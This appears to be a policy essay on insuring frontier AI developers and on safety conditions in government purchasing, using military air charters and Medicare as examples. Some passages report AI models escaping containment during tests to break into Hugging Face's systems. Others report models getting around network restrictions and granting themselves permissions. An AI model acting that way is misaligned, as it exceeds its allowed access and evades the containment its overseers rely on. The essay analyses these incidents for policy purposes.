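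Applying the exclusion would be difficult too. Without detailed records, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or poor instructions from the retailer caused the error. Insurers also have to decide whether many similar errors from one faulty dataset count as one loss or many, because policies often limit the payment for each loss. After the attacks of September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

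### Why $50 million is small for a developer

OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is six times the limit that Munich Re or AIUC offers, but only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, also says that insurers do not yet have enough money to cover frontier developers.

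Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned share offering in 2026. According to the National Law Review, the company warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that Anthropic may not be able to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in such documents, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but it does give investors reason not to assume that insurance would pay for one. Bloomberg Law notes that the filing also describes models getting around network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they did not have.

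Low limits also give insurers less reason to prevent the worst accidents, as they did at the chemical plant. If a precaution halved a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, an insurer with a $50 million limit would save only $250,000 a year on average. Even with a $300 million limit, it would save $1.5 million.

Developers can pay for much larger losses than their policies cover. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, so it already has a strong financial reason to avoid accidents of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive would preserve the incentive to be careful, because the company would still bear the cost of an accident, but it would not provide an independent inspector. Neither a developer's own assets nor today's insurance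 would be enough for an accident costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so several proposals involve compulsory cover or a government backstop.

A small policy can still be useful if it persuades a developer to let outsiders test its models. Insurers could also influence developers through the policies that protect their executives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers might sometimes deny executives this cover over a safety problem that staff had reported under a voluntary industry agreement. Executives would then have a reason to fix problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

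### Who would pay for the Hugging Face intrusion?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had done this while it was testing their hacking ability. CSIS reports that the models did not touch customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

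Hugging Face's own cyber insurance, if it had any, would be the most likely to pay for investigation and repairs. Its insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI. The two companies had no contract at the time, so OpenAI's usual liability cap would not apply, but Hugging Face or its insurer would probably have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

If they succeeded, OpenAI might have trouble finding a policy of its own that covered the claim:

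- **General liability** insurance probably would not pay, because nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged.
- **Professional liability** insurance usually covers mistakes in services for customers, and OpenAI was not providing a service to Hugging Face.
- **Cyber** insurance might depend on the definition of a "user". If the policy defines users as employees and contractors, it may not cover a model that acts on its own. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check this wording.
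- **AI insurance** often covers a named product used for its stated purpose, which might not include a model in an internal test. A policy like Munich Re's pays when a model is less accurate than promised, and inaccuracy was not the problem here.

These are judgments about typical policies, and OpenAI's could be broader. Zhu recommends that insurers agree in advance how to divide a loss that falls between several kinds of cover. This would help victims get paid sooner, but only if at least one policy covered the loss.

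The safety checks attached to today's AI insurance would probably have missed this danger. AIUC-1 is for agents that businesses deploy, and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. To reduce the chance of such an intrusion, OpenAI's insurers would have needed to ask how the company contained models during its own tests, and to send someone able to judge the answer.

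## Proposals to make AI developers carry insurance

Frontier developers decide how much insurance to buy, and insurers offer them far less coverage than a catastrophe could cost. Several scholars want the law to require more coverage. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. The detailed proposals differ over which harms a developer should have to insure and who should pay once the insurance runs out.

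### What developers would have to insure

In a 2024 paper, Trout drew on nuclear law to propose special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable for harm to outsiders, and victims could sue only the developer. The developer would have to insure this liability up to a cap, and the government would take on risks that no insurer could bear.

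Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent too much access to its systems, and the agent spreads malicious code that shuts down hospitals across the country. Victims would claim against the developer, even though the first hospital had been careless. Trout defends this rule with research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. The rule would still remove one of the hospital's reasons to be careful.

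Trout wants a cap well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, but thinks that one far above $200 billion, for example, would lead developers to scale back their work without making them more careful. Even a tenth of that, $20 billion, is more than 60 times the insurance cover OpenAI had obtained by October 2025.

Compulsory insurance might also correct for overconfidence. The company that most underestimates the danger of its models may spend the least on safety and get ahead of its rivals. If insurance were compulsory, the company would have to pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

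In the 2025 article that set out a general test of when insurance reduces harm, Trout found more reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share, and many are young companies with optimistic founders. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good if the law is well designed. He proposes a narrow requirement with high limits for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, rather than a broad requirement to carry modest cover. A captive that insures only its owner would not satisfy the requirement. The aim is to get the few major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

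Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would instead require insurance for the harms that private insurers can afford to pay for. Under the scheme in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), the government would set a minimum amount of cover, which Weil does not specify, and make sure that insurers could pay. Insurers would judge how safe each developer was and base premiums on a model's safety tests, how widely the developer releases it and how much computation went into training it. They would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a model was. They would also have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones.

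Because AI progresses quickly, Weil proposes insuring the company for a year at a time instead of insuring each model. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer started a new frontier training run or published a model's weights so that anyone could run it. This is a sensible way to keep a policy up to date, but the premium might still depend mostly on training computation, in which case developers would save money by building smaller models but very little by building safer ones. American nuclear premiums have a similar weakness, since they depend most on a reactor's size and location.

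*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would provide reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against extreme events. The middle tier differs from the nuclear industry's shared fund, which pays only for rare and very large accidents. Sharing frequent losses could encourage carelessness more than sharing rare ones, because competitors would keep paying for one developer's mistakes unless each company's contributions depended on its own claims.

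### An insurer owned by its competitors

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier AI companies insure one another through a mutual. It would enforce safety standards, organise reviews of its members' incidents and pay for shared research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped for this job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation. All three work for AIUC, which might hope to sell such a mutual its standards and tests.

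AIUC's July 2026 report describes the mutual as a non-profit insurer. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers to contribute expertise, as they do at the nuclear mutual NEIL, but not most of the money. The members would therefore pay for each other's accidents and have a reason to watch each other.

Competitors have formed mutuals before. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way. But an AI mutual, unlike a law firm's insurer, would need access to its members' most valuable secrets, because it would have to inspect unreleased models without letting other members learn how they work. Nuclear utilities had less difficulty with this in the 1980s, because most of them did not compete for customers. An AI mutual that told its members when they could release a model might also need an exemption from competition law.

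### Dividing a $5 billion loss and a $100 billion loss

Trout and colleagues propose a government backstop for losses that exceed the industry's own money. According to CSIS, their report sketches about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. However, the report's chapter on catastrophes gives similar figures, $500 million and $13 billion, for nuclear power, and a note on its diagram for AI says the proportions are illustrative, so it is safest to treat the amounts as an example.

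Suppose five developers share a $20 billion pool equally, the government pays for any losses above it, and the developer responsible owes nothing more, as under the Price-Anderson Act. The last column of the table shows who would benefit from a precaution that halved a 1% yearly chance of the larger loss.

| Who pays | $5 billion loss | $100 billion loss | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
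| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The responsible developer's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| The responsible developer, through the pool | $0.9 billion | $4 billion | $20 million |
| The other four developers, through the pool | $3.6 billion | $16 billion | $80 million |
| The government | Nothing | $79.5 billion | $397.5 million |

The industry could cover the $5 billion loss without public money, but taxpayers would cover almost 80% of the $100 billion loss. If the precaution cost $100 million a year, society would gain five times that amount, but the developer would save at most $22.5 million, even if its insurer passed on all of its own savings through a lower premium. The five developers and the insurer together would save $102.5 million, just enough to justify the cost. A mutual that could order its members to take the precaution would therefore be much more useful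 than a pool that only collected money.

This design could even make a rich developer less careful. If a company with $40 billion of its own faced unlimited liability without insurance, the precaution would save it an average of $200 million a year, so the company would pay for it. Under the shared pool, the precaution would save the company only $22.5 million a year.

The Oxford Law Blogs article supports a different arrangement, in which the responsible company pays what it can and its competitors share the rest. In the $100 billion accident, the company would lose its whole $40 billion, and each of the other four would owe $15 billion. The responsible company would keep its original incentive, and each competitor would gain an average of $75 million a year from the precaution. According to the article, this should discourage reckless racing, because each company would have a stake in its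 rivals' behaviour. Weil also favours such shared liability for losses too large to insure. The main difficulty is that some competitors might not have $15 billion, or might go bankrupt paying for an accident they could not have prevented.

Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) supports this idea. A developer might raise $500 million from investors and pay them high interest. If a specified disaster happened, the investors' money would go towards claims instead of being returned. The interest they demanded could also indicate how dangerous they thought the developer was. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough to set an accurate price without insurers' tests, and note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

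### Backstops for terrorism

Britain and the United States have both used public money to keep terrorism insurance available. Pool Re, a British mutual that reinsures commercial property, was set up in 1993 after IRA bombs in London had driven reinsurers out of the market. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, when American insurers were excluding terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, and TRIA covers a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism. Neither scheme would cover damage caused by an AI model that failed by accident.

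Under TRIA, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year. Once an insurer has passed its 20% threshold, a precaution that prevents another $100 million of damage saves it only $20 million. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of its costs later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

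Pool Re charges its members for reinsurance, which reduces the subsidy but encourages precautions only if safer customers pay less. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government backing AI insurance could ask for security measures and greater openness in return, as well as money. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which no private evaluator could produce.

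CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement to TRIA because under it the industry pays before the government does. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures would qualify, how large the losses must be and who would certify them. Without such definitions, disputes over coverage can last years, as they have in cyber insurance. The drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack and settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

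CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop but wait for better data before activating it. If private insurers coped without help, CSIS argues, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. CSIS underestimates the effect of the promise itself, because a developer that expects a rescue may take less care long before it needs one. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already make this promise implicitly, because they could not refuse help after a disaster, and that it is better to set conditions for that help beforehand.

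TRIA could also be useful even if it never paid a claim. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers in the programme to estimate what they would lose in a particular attack, and Trout and colleagues suggest choosing one that involves AI. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* likewise proposes adapting the programme to measure and manage AI risk. This would cost little, and insurers might discover how many of their policies depend on the same model.

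### Insurance depends on liability

A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack that caused $5 billion in damage, and courts held only the criminal responsible, the developer's insurer would owe the victims nothing. The insurer would then have little reason to demand better safeguards, however high the policy limit.

The Trump administration has made liability more important by resisting new safety rules. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. But few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame when both the developer and the user influenced what an agent did. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force warned developers to disclose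 incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face consequences that it did not specify and that insurers therefore cannot easily price.

California once considered putting more emphasis on liability than it does now. In 2025 it enacted a law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The limit applies to the state's penalties, so it does not by itself prevent victims from suing.

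Supporters of liability think it has an advantage over detailed rules because it grows with the risk and leaves developers to find the cheapest precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this argument to California's policymakers. It proposed letting developers and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to people outside the contract, who have no chance to negotiate.

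Trout's proposal would address the legal uncertainty directly by creating strict liability along with the duty to insure. Weil's insurance requirement would leave more for the courts to decide. If they ruled that developers were seldom responsible for what users did, insurers would charge low premiums and ask developers few questions. If they ruled the other way, a single decision could leave insurers owing far more on every developer's policy than they had expected.

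### Thousands of victims and five policyholders

CSIS argues that nuclear power is a poor template for AI, because a reactor accident happens at a known site that belongs to a regulated company, while one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

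Exclusive liability would solve part of this problem. If a fault cost 10,000 businesses $500,000 each, they could all claim from the developer, and its insurers and competitors would have to pay $5 billion. Without exclusive liability, the losses might be spread across dozens of insurers that had never examined the model. But even under strict liability, there could be 10,000 disputes over whether the model or a business's own instructions caused the loss. After a nuclear accident, an insurer can start by finding out who lived near the plant.

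The small number of developers is a harder problem. If each of five developers had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss, a mutual would need to collect about $1 billion a year to cover the average cost. Saving enough for one accident would take 20 years, and there would be a 5% chance of an accident in the first year. In practice, the mutual would have to rely on its members to pay after an accident.

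Developers might be least able to pay the pool when payment is due. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause investors to lose confidence in the whole industry. Each developer could then owe the pool $4 billion just as its share price collapsed and its credit dried up. To be credible, an AI mutual would need a rule like NEIL's on its members' credit and collateral.

One advantage of a small membership is that each member gains more from another's precautions. In the earlier nuclear example, a better backup pump at one plant was worth only about $8,000 a year per reactor to the other owners. In the AI example, the precaution would save each of the other four developers an average of $20 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of inspectors.

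A compulsory insurance law could also stop developers from operating if nobody would sell them enough cover. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, "that is the system working". This is persuasive if the premium is high because the developer is careless, but a careful developer might be unable to buy $20 billion of cover at any price because insurers lacked the money. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the requirement in steps as the market grew, though early policies would then do little to prevent the worst accidents.

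### Harm above the limit

Weil accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor when a risk is so extreme that losses would far exceed any policy limit. Such losses could be enormous. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and Trout and colleagues regard scenarios above $50 billion as almost uninsurable in ordinary private markets.

Liability law may also exclude much of the damage from an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including lost economic output. Deaths and destroyed property accounted for only $56 billion of this. Even a fully insured developer might never have to pay for a recession that followed an AI disaster.

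Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. Suppose that each year a careless practice has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which the developer could never pay for, and a 5% chance of causing a small accident with $10 million of damage. The disaster's expected harm is $100 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to award about $2 billion in punitive damages after each small accident, on top of compensation.

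This would give developers a strong reason to fix dangerous practices early, but courts would struggle to apply it. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and experts might disagree by a factor of 100. The award in this example would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten times compensation or more will seldom be constitutional. Congress or the states might have to pass a statute allowing such penalties. Developers would also have more reason to conceal small accidents. Some scholars would limit or abolish punitive damages for AI catastrophes, because unpredictable awards make liability harder to insure.

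Weil also argues that the precautions against insurable and uninsurable harm are largely the same. Better security makes a model harder to steal, and better containment could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion and could also prevent something much worse. This is probably true of escapes and break-ins, but it is less convincing for dangers that produce few ordinary insurance claims. An insurer could reduce its payouts by getting a developer to make its chatbot more cautious about medical advice, without reducing the chance that someone uses the model to design a biological weapon.

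### No mandate yet

Weil and CSIS discuss the main American AI bills of 2026, and neither identifies one that would make developers carry insurance. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Weil thinks an amendment would be enough to link this requirement to insurance. Congress would still have to settle the difficult questions of how much cover to require, which harms it should include and what happens if nobody sells it.

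State lawmakers have also concentrated on checks and reporting. Illinois and New York require outside audits of frontier developers, and Connecticut has approved a voluntary verification scheme. Audits could give insurers useful information, but passing one would not give a developer more money to compensate victims.

### A shared record of incidents

Incident reporting has broader support than compulsory insurance, partly because insurers and their critics both want better data. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Trout and colleagues want compulsory national disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. CSIS proposes a similar system, to be built before any backstop.

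The voluntary database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and people who report an incident get some protection from punishment. CSIS proposes similar protection for companies, whose reports could not be used in lawsuits or released under freedom-of-information requests. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

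As with the proposed protection for cyberattack investigations, victims might lose useful evidence, though a law could still let them obtain the underlying records in the usual way. Because the reports would be anonymous, an insurer could use the database to learn how often a certain kind of agent fails, but not to charge more to the developer whose agents failed most often. To calculate the failure rate, the insurer would also need to know how many agents were in use, as with reports of cyberattacks.

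CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to disclose than software flaws, since attackers cannot use a report that a model invented a medical code. This is true of many ordinary errors, but not of the incident at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. A public database would have to withhold details of such a flaw until companies had fixed it, while giving other developers enough information to check their own systems.

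## Safety as a condition of public purchase and payment: military air charter and Medicare

Requiring AI developers to carry insurance would take a new law, but a government can attach safety conditions to anything it already buys. It can buy only from suppliers that pass an inspection, write safety duties into the contract, or withhold payment for bad results. A school district could do all three with its bus company by inspecting the garage before signing, requiring drug tests for drivers, and paying less after an avoidable crash.

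The district needs different information for each approach. An inspector who visits the garage has to predict how the company will behave for the next few years. Requiring the company to test drivers does little unless the district can find out whether the tests happen. If the district pays by results, it doesn't have to watch how the company works, but serious crashes may be too rare to reveal much, and the company has a reason to blame them on someone else.

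The American government has tried all three on a large scale. The Defense Department inspects the airlines that carry its troops. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, sets conditions for the hospitals it pays and refuses to pay extra for treating some of the harm they cause.

### The crash at Gander

On 12 December 1985 an Arrow Air DC-8 crashed just after taking off from Gander, Newfoundland, killing eight crew members and 248 American soldiers on their way home from peacekeeping duty in the Sinai. The Multinational Force and Observers, the international body that runs the peacekeeping mission, had chartered the aircraft. Arrow was also a regular supplier to the American military, and the Air Force alone paid it about $34 million for charters in a single year.

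Congress asked its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), how the military chose its airlines. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1987) reports that the peacekeeping body relied on the FAA to judge whether airlines were safe, and treated the Air Force's approval as further evidence. But the Air Force also relied heavily on the FAA, which was short of inspectors.

The FAA already had reason to worry about military charters. In 1984 it had inspected airlines across the country far more intensively than usual. GAO's *Airline Inspections* (1986) used the results to compare 21 airlines that had Air Force contracts with 120 that did not:

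| | With Air Force contracts | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious safety criticisms per 100 inspections | 23 | 13 |
| Unsatisfactory inspections | 14% | 10% |
| Airlines the FAA chose for a second, deeper inspection | 43% | 15% |

Arrow had about 70 serious criticisms per 100 inspections, the ninth-worst rate of the 141 airlines. The FAA finished analysing the inspections in April 1985, eight months before the crash, but did not give the Defense Department the results. It also failed to mention that it had fined Arrow $34,000.

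GAO did not investigate why the military's airlines did worse. Price may be part of the reason, at least for short domestic charters, which the Army gave to the lowest bidder. Good maintenance is expensive and hard for a customer to see, so an airline that neglects it can bid less. A buyer that compares only prices may therefore choose worse airlines than ordinary passengers would.

The military did little checking of its own. The Air Force had four people to survey airlines, and its rules did not require them to talk to pilots or mechanics, or to visit the outside companies that maintained some airlines' aircraft. The Army had no survey for 23 of its charter airlines. In one year its staff rode on four of its 1,089 charter flights. Passengers sent the Army about 50,000 comment forms a year, but it was months behind in opening them.

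### Surveys, suspensions and the burden of proof

In November 1986 Congress made safety a condition of military charter contracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Charter air transportation of members of the armed forces or cargo*, the Defense Department may hire only airlines that meet FAA standards, have at least 12 months of experience with similar flights, and pass a technical safety evaluation that includes inspecting some of their aircraft. GAO noted that the 12-month figure was a compromise not based on any analysis. The 1986 law also required a visit to each airline every two years, a review of its performance every six months, and an inspection of the aircraft in the 72 hours before each international charter left the United States. In 2021 Congress extended the charter law to cargo flights.

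The Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense Commercial Air Transportation Quality and Safety Review Program* (2002) sets out what the inspectors look for. Some criteria are precise. The captain and first officer on a passenger charter must have at least 250 hours between them in that type of aircraft, and the airline must use the actual weights of passengers and cargo in its calculations. At Gander the crew had used average weights, and investigators estimated that the aircraft was about 12,000 pounds heavier than the crew thought. Other criteria are much vaguer, and the inspectors have to use their own judgment about them. For example, managers must make safety their first priority, and evidence of "sound fiscal policy" must be clear throughout the company.

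A board of four generals or civilians of similar rank decides which airlines to approve. The board must meet within 72 hours of a fatal accident, and any two members can immediately stop the military from using an airline, without warning the airline first. This temporary ban normally lasts up to 30 days. To suspend the airline for longer, the board must offer it a hearing, where the airline must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it can fly safely.

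As a buyer, the military has an important advantage over a regulator. It can refuse an airline when the evidence is uncertain, because the airline can still carry other customers. The FAA generally has to prove its case to revoke an airline's certificate, and the airline may lose its whole business if the FAA succeeds. The military's contracts also allow it to suspend an airline after a serious accident on a flight unrelated to the military. An airline that earns $30 million a year from military charters would lose $15 million in sales during a six-month suspension, and the government can reduce any minimum payment it had guaranteed.

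Five years after the crash, GAO's *Military Airlift* (1990) reported that the military had carried out most of its recommendations. A new office had five teams for surveying airlines, inspections of waiting aircraft had spread from seven air bases to more than 150 commercial airports, and the FAA now shared its findings. The Defense Department's inspector general also found that the military had made nearly all the changes.

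These audits examined procedures and provided little evidence about accidents. In the mid-1980s the Air Force and Army together arranged roughly 2,700 passenger charters a year. If surveys reduced the chance of a fatal crash from two in a million flights to one in a million, they would prevent one crash about every 370 years. It is also unclear whether better surveys would have prevented the crash at Gander. Five of the nine members of the Canadian board that investigated it blamed ice on the wings, while the other four blamed a fire on board and a loss of power. A retired Supreme Court judge then reviewed the record and concluded that it did not establish any cause.

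### ValuJet

The Defense Department's rejection of ValuJet is a better sign that the surveys can detect danger. In August 1995 the department turned down the fast-growing discount airline, which wanted to carry military passengers, because of serious deficiencies in its quality assurance. The FAA let ValuJet keep flying. On 11 May 1996 one of its DC-9s crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The airline agreed to suspend all its flights on 18 June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*. Investigators traced the crash to a fire involving oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had handled improperly, and criticised ValuJet for not supervising the contractor.

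The military's inspectors had identified a real weakness, but their refusal to approve ValuJet protected only military passengers. A public buyer can stop using a supplier it finds dangerous, while other customers continue to use that supplier. If the FAA had treated the refusal as a reason to inspect ValuJet again at once, the survey might have done much more good.

One correct warning does not show how reliable the surveys are. The Defense Department could test them by comparing later accidents and equipment failures at airlines that narrowly passed and airlines that narrowly failed. Outsiders would find this difficult because the department can keep confidential some of the safety information that airlines volunteer. INPO keeps its ratings of nuclear plants private for the same reason.

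### Medicare's private inspectors

Medicare has a similar power over hospitals. To receive its payments, a hospital must meet the "conditions of participation", federal rules covering areas including nursing, infection control, medical records and fire safety. A hospital that stops meeting them can lose its Medicare income.

Private accreditors, rather than the government, carry out routine inspections of most hospitals. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it let hospitals qualify through accreditation by what is now the Joint Commission, a non-profit. The federal government has since approved other accreditors. State agencies inspect hospitals that do not seek accreditation, and re-inspect some of those that have it.

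A hospital pays its accreditor and can switch to another, so the accreditor has a financial reason not to be too strict. In 2004 GAO examined 500 accredited hospitals that state agencies had re-inspected between 2000 and 2002. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed such problems at 123 of them. Some problems may have developed between the two inspections, although Medicare officials tried to exclude those. The Joint Commission has since made its visits unannounced, among other changes to its methods.

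Missing violations matters less if they have little effect on patients. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, published in the BMJ. They compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies inspected, using the records of more than four million Medicare patients from 2014 to 2017:

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
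| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 common medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six common operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant by the study's standard. Patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had no better outcomes than those accredited by its competitors.

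The gap in medical deaths is four per 1,000 patients, which would matter if accreditation caused it. But the two groups of hospitals differ in size and location, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences. Their study suggests that private accreditors and state inspectors are about equally effective, but it cannot show whether either makes hospitals safer, because it did not compare them with hospitals that nobody inspected.

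Other research is more favourable. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals followed recommended treatments more often than other hospitals in 2004 and had improved more by 2008. Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission, and the study measured treatment, not survival. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five did not. Several compared hospitals by how closely they complied with accreditation standards. As with the English hospitals that earned insurance discounts, good management could explain both the compliance and the healthier patients.

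Medicare's threat to stop paying is also hard to carry out. Unlike the Defense Department, which can hire another airline, Medicare often has no other hospital to send a heart attack patient to. If it stops paying the only hospital in a rural county, the hospital may close, and elderly patients may have to travel much further in an emergency. Medicare therefore usually accepts a plan to correct the problems.

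### How Medicare desegregated hospitals

Medicare was in a much stronger position in 1966, before it had paid any hospital. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned racial discrimination in programmes that received federal money, but many hospitals still segregated Black patients or refused to admit them. President Johnson's administration decided that when Medicare began on 1 July, it would pay only hospitals that had integrated.

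The office responsible had five staff, no travel budget and almost 8,000 facilities to certify, according to *Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (Smith, 2023). It recruited hundreds of volunteers from other parts of the government, and civil rights activists helped them find out what was happening inside hospitals. In April fewer than half of the country's hospitals complied, and in the South only a quarter did. The office had certified 62% by mid-May and more than 95% by July.

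Some hospitals tried to deceive inspectors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one that dressed a white administrator as a patient and put them in a room with a Black patient. Another placed four comatose patients of different races side by side. Trainers had warned the inspectors about such tricks and told them that taking down signs and moving a few patients was not enough.

The money gave hospitals a strong reason to comply. Peter Libassi, who led the civil rights unit at the department that ran Medicare, told Bunk that hospitals were hoping to get about 25% of their income from the department that year. For a hospital with an income of $4 million, refusing to integrate would have cost $1 million a year. The government could also withhold the money without closing a hospital that already depended on it. Inspectors could see segregated wards and entrances, but would have found it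 much harder to judge how well a hospital prevented infections.

Even so, only 34% of hospital beds in Mississippi were in compliance when Medicare began. Researchers disagree about how integration affected patients' health. An early analysis concluded that it saved thousands of Black infants' lives, but did not account for the strong decline in Black infant deaths already under way. A later study of five Southern states compared counties whose hospitals qualified for Medicare at different times, and found that access to a qualifying hospital had little, if any, effect on Black infant mortality. Ending formal segregation was still an achievement, but even a buyer that gets exactly what it asks for may not make people measurably healthier.

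### Refusing to pay for infections

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each patient, based on the diagnosis and treatment. Complications can move the patient into a higher-paying category. Until 2008 the system could not separate illnesses a patient arrived with from harm the hospital had caused, so a hospital could be paid more when a patient caught an infection there.

On 1 October 2008 Medicare stopped paying extra for eight kinds of complication it considered reasonably preventable, and the following year it expanded the list to ten, according to *Chief nursing officers’ perspectives on Medicare’s hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*. The list included certain catheter infections, serious falls, severe pressure sores, and objects that surgeons left inside patients. Critics objected that even excellent hospitals could not prevent every case.

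Suppose Medicare pays $12,000 for an operation on a patient without complications and $18,000 for one with a major complication. If a catheter gives an otherwise healthy patient a bloodstream infection, the new rule reduces the hospital's payment from $18,000 to $12,000. But if the patient also arrived with severe heart failure, the hospital still receives $18,000, because the heart failure alone qualifies for the higher payment.

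Most patients with these complications were sick enough for the second case to apply. *Medicare's Policy Not to Pay for Treating Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (McNair, Luft and Bindman, 2009) used Californian records to estimate the rule's effect for six of the conditions. Medicare would have reduced its payment for only 3% of affected patients, and the country's roughly 3,500 hospitals would have lost a total of about $1.1 million a year, or about $300 each.

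It is therefore not surprising that *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) found no effect. The study followed 398 hospitals or hospital systems from 2006 to 2011, tracking two kinds of catheter infection that Medicare had stopped paying extra for, as well as pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover. All three were already declining before the rule took effect in October 2008, and none declined noticeably faster afterwards.

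Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015) reached a different result in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*. Using a nursing-quality database covering 1,381 hospitals, they found that after the rule began, the trend improved by 11% for bloodstream infections from central catheters and by 10% for urinary infections from catheters. They found no significant change in pressure sores or injuries from falls.

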